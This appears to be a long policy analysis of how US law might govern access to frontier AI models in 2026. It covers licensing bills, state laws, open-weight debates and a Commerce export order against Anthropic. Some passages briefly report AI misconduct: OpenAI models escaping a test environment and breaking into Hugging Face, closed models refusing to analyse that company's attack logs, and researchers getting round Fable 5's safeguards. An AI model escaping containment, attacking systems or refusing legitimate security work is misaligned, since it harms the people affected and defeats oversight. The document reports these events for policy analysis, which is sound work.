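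Shutting out allies is a fault of that order, not of arms licensing itself. The State Department has long exempted many defence exports to Canada from licensing, and in 2024 it added a broad exemption for Britain and Australia. The argument of Hendrycks and colleagues is also no reason to cut off a Canadian law office. Allied customers still have to plan for the order as issued, and HSF Kramer advises businesses to prepare for the sudden loss of American models.

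Existing export law also fits AI awkwardly. From 2009 the Commerce Department advised cloud companies that renting out computing power to foreign customers was not in itself an export, which leaves it debatable whether sending a model's answer from a server counts as one. Export rules on dual-use technology generally do not cover material that its owner has published, which includes most open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Commerce Control List, but it excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with it. These gaps are one reason to write a statute specifically for AI.

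### What Congress and Anthropic propose

Three proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties (LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*), and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (press release, Targeted News Service).

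All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes stopping AI development but supports slowing it.

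| Proposal | What triggers review | Who tests | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 operations (July text) | Independent verification organisations | A model it finds dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Any such release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Use of a model inside or outside the company | Government evaluators based in the company | A release that looks unacceptably dangerous; growth in capability beyond set limits |
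| Amodei's plan | Commercial release; use of a much stronger model to build the next one | Outside testers, and evaluators based in the company | Risky training |

The July FRONTIER Act also sorted developers into tiers. It placed a developer in the higher tiers according to what the developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

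Only the MONITOR Act clearly requires permission for every covered release. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The FRONTIER Act is closer to a veto, because a developer may release its model unless the regulator steps in. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two, since models would have to meet government standards and the commerce secretary could block a release.

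The difference between a licence and a veto matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because an overworked agency keeps models off the market under a licence but lets them through under a veto. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint goes further towards letting models through. It would make evaluation before release mandatory, but the evaluator could not block a model, and after a deadline the developer could ship it anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that this requirement would constrain developers only as far as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation allows. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems.

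The timing of the proposals is hard to compare because they delay different things. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. That rule delays the next model rather than the sale of the current one, so business customers would notice only that new products came out more slowly.

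As their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, these plans would all license the product rather than have officials approve individual buyers. In a June essay Amodei wrote that the best analogy for AI, at least at its current stage, is to cars, aeroplanes or drugs, and proposed mandatory technical testing on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency certifies an aircraft design but does not then pick the airlines that may fly it. Under such a law, an insurer would wait for approval along with everyone else and then buy freely. Arms licensing is distinctive because it controls who the customers are, and for AI that control has so far come from the executive branch.

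### Who would benefit from a licence

Critics of licensing suspect that large developers want it because smaller rivals could not afford it. The cost of a safety evaluation depends little on how many customers a company has. OpenAI, then the best-known company in the field, openly called for licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

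Thresholds partly address this concern. A start-up that builds on someone else's model or trains a small one would not reach 10^26 operations, but a company trying to join the leaders would, and it would have to pay for compliance before it had the revenue to cover it.

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and its terms complicate the suspicion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk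 to the Commerce Department. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and sees this as putting business interest ahead of safety. A company using licences to keep rivals out would presumably want a stricter law. The draft fits better with a company that wants protection from another sudden order, and Amodei's plan a month later was broader. Forecasters should not assume that a developer who publicly supports licensing wants a strong licence.

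The draft would also let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, a weakness that matters for any system of private testing. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky securities received top grades. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards to see how they fail. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with about five laboratories to examine, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

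### State laws that stop short of permission

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires government approval before a release. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around a lighter duty for developers to write, publish and follow safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting limit and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

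Illinois goes furthest. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor can embarrass a company and give prosecutors evidence, but cannot block a model's release.

Anthropic supported all three laws. By June 2026 Amodei thought they were insufficient because the risks they were meant to reveal had arrived. The state laws can show whether a developer kept its promises, while a licence would let officials act before anyone was hurt. Acting early matters most when the harm would be sudden and irreversible, as with an engineered pathogen, and less for fraud or faulty advice, where courts can award victims compensation afterwards.

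Federal law could still displace these statutes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause in the Great American AI Act that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. That act was a June discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could add its own permission requirement.

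### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment is a particular obstacle to licensing weights, because courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that makes people get the government's permission before they publish, known as a *prior restraint*. When the government required licences to publish encryption software in the 1990s, some federal judges held that source code was speech. It is harder to argue that weights are speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works, and people download weights mainly to make a computer do something. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study and build on them, much as they publish data.

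Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films. The censor had to go to court to justify a ban, could hold up the film only briefly in the meantime, and had to leave the final decision to a judge who would rule promptly. In export licensing, by contrast, the applicant must persuade the government, the review can take months, and Congress has exempted most decisions on dual-use goods from the usual court review.

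The problem is less acute for hosted access. A licence to sell a service to foreign customers looks more like ordinary trade regulation, and the developer can still publish what it likes about the model. A rule requiring approval for each change to a model's outputs would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

If a licence for weights included the *Freedman* protections, officials would need to prove the danger to a judge quickly, perhaps with evidence that they could not disclose without teaching others how to cause the harm. Losing in court would also be more serious for the government than for a film board, because it could not withdraw the weights once people had copied them.

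## The case for leaving access to the market

People who would leave access to the market doubt that any single model matters as much as supporters of utility rules or licensing assume. An insurer that can replace one model with another does not depend on a developer the way a farmer with only one line nearby depended on the railway. Vetting customers also protects very little if a hacker whom one company turns away can download a similar model elsewhere. On this view, competition and open weights will spread AI faster and more cheaply than a regulator could, and existing law can punish fraud, hacking or discrimination whether or not the culprit used AI.

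The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument against restricting access in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Technology companies made a more commercial version of it in a July 2026 open letter. The word "commodity" is relevant to both arguments, but economists use it more narrowly than most people do.

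### What makes a good a commodity

In economics, a commodity is a good whose buyers do not care who produced it. Wheat became one in Chicago in the 1850s, when the city's Board of Trade began sorting it into standard grades. A miller could then order a thousand bushels of a grade without inspecting any farmer's crop. When many sellers offer the same grade, a farmer who asks for more than the going rate sells nothing, because buyers can easily go elsewhere. Competition pushes the price towards *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more bushel.

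How well hosted models fit this description depends mostly on whether their weights are public.

| Condition | Wheat | Newest closed models | Hosted open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common grades | Official grades | None; each model behaves differently | Every host can run the same weights |
| Many sellers | Thousands of farms | One developer per model, plus its cloud resellers | Any company with enough chips |
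| Low switching costs | Almost none | Moderate; prompts, tests and connected software need adjusting | Low between hosts of the same model |
| Price near marginal cost | Usually, over time | No; buyers pay extra for the best | Roughly, since the weights are free |

Business customers were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models in July 2026, despite a backlash over cost and restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). This suggests that the models are not a commodity like wheat, which buyers treat as the same whichever farm it comes from. Open-weight models are much closer to a commodity, but the same model may vary in quality between hosts, because a host can save money by running a compressed version that makes more mistakes.

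The number of suitable models also depends on the task. An insurer that wants to sort incoming letters by subject could probably use any of a dozen models and choose by price. If it wants software that handles a complicated claim from start to finish, it may find only one or two good enough. In a July 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Narayanan and Akash Kapur warned that AI's escape from the "commodity trap" could lock businesses in to their suppliers.

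A commodity can also exist under any of the four regimes. Uranium concentrate has standard specifications and published prices, yet its exporters need licences. Electricity is uniform, and households often buy it from a regulated utility. Novels are not commodities, because readers rarely accept one in place of another, but they sell in an open market. If AI models became interchangeable, a government could still impose a duty to serve or require licences. The case for a duty to serve would be weaker, though, because customers could switch providers, and the case for licences would be weaker because dangerous users could do the same.

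### Futures on computing power

Computing power is closer to a commodity like wheat than any closed model is. In May 2026 CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, and the data company Silicon Data announced the first computing power futures, contracts that fix a price today for settlement later. In August CME scheduled two contracts to launch on 5 October, pending regulatory review. *CME and Silicon Data to launch compute futures on October 5* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes CME as having the early lead over competing exchanges.

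Each contract covers 730 hours on one processor, or a month of continuous use, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. One contract follows an index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip, and the other follows an index for its newer B200. The contracts settle in cash, without delivery of chips, and CME planned to list monthly contracts up to three years ahead.

Suppose a start-up expects to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next spring and buys 1,000 futures contracts. If the rental price then rises by 50 cents an hour per chip, the start-up pays $365,000 more for its chips but gains the same amount on its futures, provided that its cloud company charges in line with the index. A cloud company worried that prices will fall could sell the same contracts.

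Active trading in H100 hours would show that buyers treat one company's hours as much the same as another's. Prices for later months would also show whether traders expect a shortage. Shortages matter for access because developers have cited scarce capacity when cutting customers off, as Anthropic did with Windsurf.

But the contracts cover the machines, not the answers that models produce on them. A similar contract for model output would need a standard grade of answer, because a million tokens from a weak model are worth less than a million from a strong one. A market can also have futures without being competitive or free of government control. Both contracts track chips designed by one company and subject to US export controls.

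### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed almost as well as the best American models when it appeared in July 2026. Its release prompted a group of companies to send a letter on 24 July urging Washington not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports had suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using them.

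The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had 25 signatories in its original version (Nvidia, 2026), including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and Amazon also signed after the first release. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations.

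The signatories argue that open weights let a business use a cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. Customers can also adapt the models, keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. Relying on a few closed models, they say, creates single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but answer that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff. They want protections against harms that have actually occurred, and government help for start-ups and researchers to get computing power.

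Many advocates of leaving access to the market stand to profit. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so every popular open model brings it customers. Other companies stood to lose models they used if those models were banned. Michele Catasta of Replit, a coding platform, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

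OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both developers were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI could consistently warn about the risks and oppose a ban, and signing did not commit it to publish its own best model. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it would resist licensing in general.

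Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, said the companies missing from the letter were more interesting than those on it, according to The Next Web, and critics suspected Anthropic of protecting its closed models. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic, saying that the company had never advocated a ban and calling open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American developers from competition but do little against terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

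Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending a population takes years. He would settle such questions by testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

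The letter offers little protection to ordinary businesses that buy hosted access. Washington could do everything the signatories asked and still require approval before Anthropic or OpenAI sold a new closed model.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is broader, because it covers licences for closed models as well as bans on open ones. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, closely enough for the lessons of those technologies to apply. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

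Narayanan and Kapoor's case against controlling models starts from the limited information a model has about its user. A criminal who wants to steal an employee's password may ask a model to write a friendly email. A marketing department could make the same request, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Refusing all such requests would lose the developer honest customers, while accepting them would help some criminals. They would therefore rely mainly on defences at the target, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training. These have worked against human criminals for decades, and they protect people whichever model the attacker used.

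Similar reasoning applies to legal uses. Most high-risk industries already have rules that cover companies whether or not they use AI. An insurance regulator can act against an insurer that wrongly denies claims without finding out which software made the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against labelling a whole industry high-risk, because an insurer may use one model to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms.

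Narayanan and Kapoor use *nonproliferation* to mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, and they reject such policies, including licences, export controls and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that training keeps getting cheaper, and that malicious users can ignore a licence. In their view, the controls would also concentrate the market, so one flaw in a popular model could expose everyone who built on it, as worms once spread through computers that all ran Windows. They also argue, as a matter of political principle, that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

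*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, sets a higher bar for measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict people who did not cause it, or bypass the normal process of government. The June order against Anthropic had all three features. Officials feared misuse that had not yet happened, the burden fell on the developer and its customers, and the Commerce Department acted without a new law.

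These arguments leave room for some regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They consider a short period of testing before release a relatively mild intervention if it gives defenders time to prepare. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and environmental damage.

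### When outsiders bear the harm

The price a buyer and a seller agree on for a model can leave out its cost to third parties, such as a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack. Economists call such a cost an *externality*, and it is the standard reason for regulating a market that otherwise works well.

In the summer of 2026, AI companies' badly designed tests led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, according to MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. The models had not been released, so a licence for selling them would have come too late and rules on customers would have been irrelevant. The incidents undermine any confidence that developers will protect outsiders voluntarily, but they support rules on testing and development more than rules on access.

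Courts could make whoever causes harm pay for it, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this has limits because it can be hard to prove what caused an injury. They contrast faulty cars, which are fairly easy to blame for a crash, with social media, whose effects on users researchers still dispute. A hacker may never be identified, let alone the model that helped. And no court could make a company pay the full cost of a pandemic, which would exceed everything the company owned.

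For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on making the later steps of an attack harder. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. Those checks work whether the recipe came from a model, a textbook or a former weapons scientist. But somebody has to put them in place first, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say governments have underinvested for years.

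Narayanan and Kapoor have a better precedent on hacking. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws faster than people can. Defenders adopted the same tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But the earlier transition was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short while.

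They also acknowledge that their best-known argument does not apply to attackers. Businesses adopt AI slowly because they have to retrain staff and rebuild procedures, which limits how fast it can change the economy, but attackers do not face that delay. The case for an open market therefore depends on whether defences can improve in time, and it is stronger for hacking than for disease.

A deeper disagreement is about how powerful AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation would be appealing, and perhaps necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence that people could not control. They do not think a compromise would work, because spreading models widely would increase that danger while reducing another. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, suggests that their essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. But the normal-technology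 view does not depend on slow technical progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want policy to center on society's ability to absorb shocks.

### Few sellers and refused customers

The market argument is weakest if only a few companies can ever offer the best models, but its defenders reply that rivals catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, and Kimi K3 gave that claim some support.

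How long that lasts may depend on distillation. Amodei says that large-scale distillation lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need, and he proposes that Washington stop it. The letter's signatories defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want only targeted remedies for unlawful copying. Axios also reports critics' complaint that Anthropic is poorly placed to object after paying $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. If Washington did stop large-scale distillation, the followers could fall further behind, and American customers would have fewer substitutes for the leading models.

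When access is left to the market, sellers can also refuse a customer. This happened to Hugging Face in July, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into its systems. According to Axios, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so the company used open models on its own machines. It did not need a regulator to get help, even though the leading sellers would not provide it.

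That option works only if an open model is good enough for the job. It would not help a firm that needed Mythos and failed Anthropic's vetting. Competition gives developers some reason to avoid needless refusals, but Anthropic's strong sales despite customers' complaints suggest that the pressure on a leading developer is modest. People who favor the market have to accept some of these refusals if they want companies, rather than officials, to judge customers.

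### An open market by choice or by default

Congress could leave access to the market deliberately, for example by forbidding agencies to require approval of a model, or by failing to pass anything. The two would look the same on the day a forecasting question is settled, because a business could buy any model that a developer was willing to sell.

Market access would probably last longer under a statutory ban on licensing than without one. An agency would need a new law to get around the ban. Without the ban, officials can use whatever powers they already have, as the Commerce Department did in June. The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 is no substitute for a statute, since a president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

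If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about American government, inaction may not preserve the market for long. Preparing society for AI misuse would require Congress to legislate and spend money, and agencies to work together. They write that the federal government is bad at this, and by May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Restricting a developer is easier, since the president can do it alone. If Congress neither licenses models nor pays for better defences, hospitals and power grids will be exposed when the next serious attack comes, and the White House will have export powers ready to use.

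## The export order of June 2026 and the approval system that followed

The Commerce Department first used its export powers against a hosted AI model on 12 June 2026. Within hours, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. The government withdrew the order 18 days later. Washington can clearly cut off a frontier model in practice, but the law may not allow it, and officials have not said whether they want to make approval a regular condition of sale.

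### From a limited release to a shutdown

Anthropic restricted the technology before the government did. In April it announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and decided that it was too dangerous to sell to the public. According to a commentator's blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic first gave access to about a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and then to about 40 more organisations. By June the programme, called Project Glasswing, had 150 members in more than 15 countries.

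President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its licensing disclaimer provides only that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, so agencies can still require one under other laws. A later section preserves departments' existing powers and gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. Anthropic therefore could not have relied on the disclaimer when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement ten days later.

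Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general sale and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, then reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a 24-hour scramble followed. Officials seem to have tried persuasion first. Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

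Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

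The order did not require a licence for sales to Americans. They lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A provider that had already verified its users' citizenship could have kept serving an American insurer with an all-American staff. For forecasting, the June order therefore counts as a binding permission requirement for foreign users that also cut off Americans in practice.

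The two sides still disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models already on sale, including one of the company's cheapest, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's testing centre. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve an is-informed letter. Commerce could therefore stop the sale of the models without consulting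 them.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Bove, the annex lists more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic still needed a licence to supply any other foreign user, and Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

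This part of the episode most resembled arms licensing, because the government approved customers by name. It lasted four days. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, reports of serious weaknesses, and dedicated staff and computing power for official testing. Anthropic presents these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, but it made them while its best products were off the market.

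Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. The draft rates each method by how much a user gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack become possible, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover the method. By Anthropic's account, the June report would have scored low on at least the first criterion. The government had no published scale of its own. Anthropic argued on 12 June that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness, developers could release almost nothing, since nobody yet knows how to make a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards.

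### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS send an "is-informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

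The first objection is that a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for keeping a model from a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

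The government also has to show that a model is something export law controls. The law covers goods, software and "technology", defined as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Weights probably qualify, and the Biden administration's abandoned rule would have controlled them. Lutnick's order covered the models themselves, without identifying what else they were necessary to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated a model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code.

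The hardest step for the government is to justify extending export controls from the model to its answers. Suppose a French engineer in Chicago asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula. Under the deemed export rule, Anthropic needs a licence to serve the engineer only if doing so counts as a "release" of technology or source code. The engineer sees the corrected formula but not the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that neither briefly seeing an item nor having theoretical or potential access to it is necessarily a release. The essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat a prompt and its answer as a release. If they are not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

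If a user is in Paris, the government would have to argue that Anthropic had sent the model abroad, even though the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border.

BIS itself took the position, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies across the industry rely on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. BIS can change its position, but it would find it awkward to defend a new reading that it had applied to one company in a private letter while still publishing the old one.

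Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items already under export control. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. If the bill passed, the government would no longer need to rely on a broad reading of "release", but it would still have to show that a model is a controlled item.

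### The best case for the government

The government's strongest argument concerns distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. If foreign developers can do this, hosted access gradually transfers the technology itself. Anthropic has said repeatedly that Chinese laboratories distill its models, so it would struggle to call the danger theoretical.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to software. Programmers can read source code, while machines run object code. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same logic, access to a model should not count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy the model. The analogy has some force, but the exclusion applies only to foreign nationals inside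 the United States, and sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. Distillation also differs from occasional reverse engineering if rivals really do it on an industrial scale.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that a model's answer counts as technology when it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. It would suit a narrow rule against supplying, say, weapons designs to foreign customers, but it fits the June order badly because the government restricted whole models, including answers that contain no such information, such as spreadsheet formulas.

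The administration could have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so restricting access to a model would be easier to justify under sanctions law than under export law. But Congress has barred the president from using sanctions law to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

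Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the underlying difficulty is that a system built to control things now has to control capabilities. On the published arguments, the government would probably lose a case about the engineer in Chicago but would have a much better chance in one about a Chinese military laboratory distilling the model from Beijing. A court might also avoid the question, since Congress has exempted most export decisions on dual-use goods from ordinary judicial review, and a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers altogether.

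### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech made that argument in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argues that the order exceeded both the export statute and the emergency-powers law behind sanctions, and stresses its contractual right to use Fable 5.

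The government lifted the controls a week later. As of early December there appears to be no ruling on whether hosted access is an export, and Legion may never get one, because a court normally dismisses a case once there is nothing left to remedy. Legion could answer that a defendant should not escape judgment by temporarily stopping the conduct being challenged, and that Lutnick explicitly kept the power to restore the restrictions. Legion's position weakens as Fable 5 ages and another ban on it becomes unlikely.

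Anthropic was better placed to sue because the order named it, but it negotiated instead. Bove mentions the company's federal contracts and its plans to go public as reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. Speed was another reason. Negotiation restored Fable 5 in 18 days, while Anthropic's separate lawsuit against the Pentagon took from March to late August to reach a full ruling, though the judge granted temporary protection earlier. A developer that replaces its best model every few months gains little from winning in court after the model is obsolete. Legal doubts about the June order may therefore restrain the government less than they would in an industry whose products change more slowly.

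### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. It had planned an open launch, but after a request from the government it offered the models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described the process as sending names and receiving feedback. In the company's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, was still below its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

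Ordinary businesses waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6, roughly as long as they had been without Fable 5. The legal position was different because OpenAI had agreed to a request, though it did so two weeks after Anthropic had reportedly refused one and received an order.

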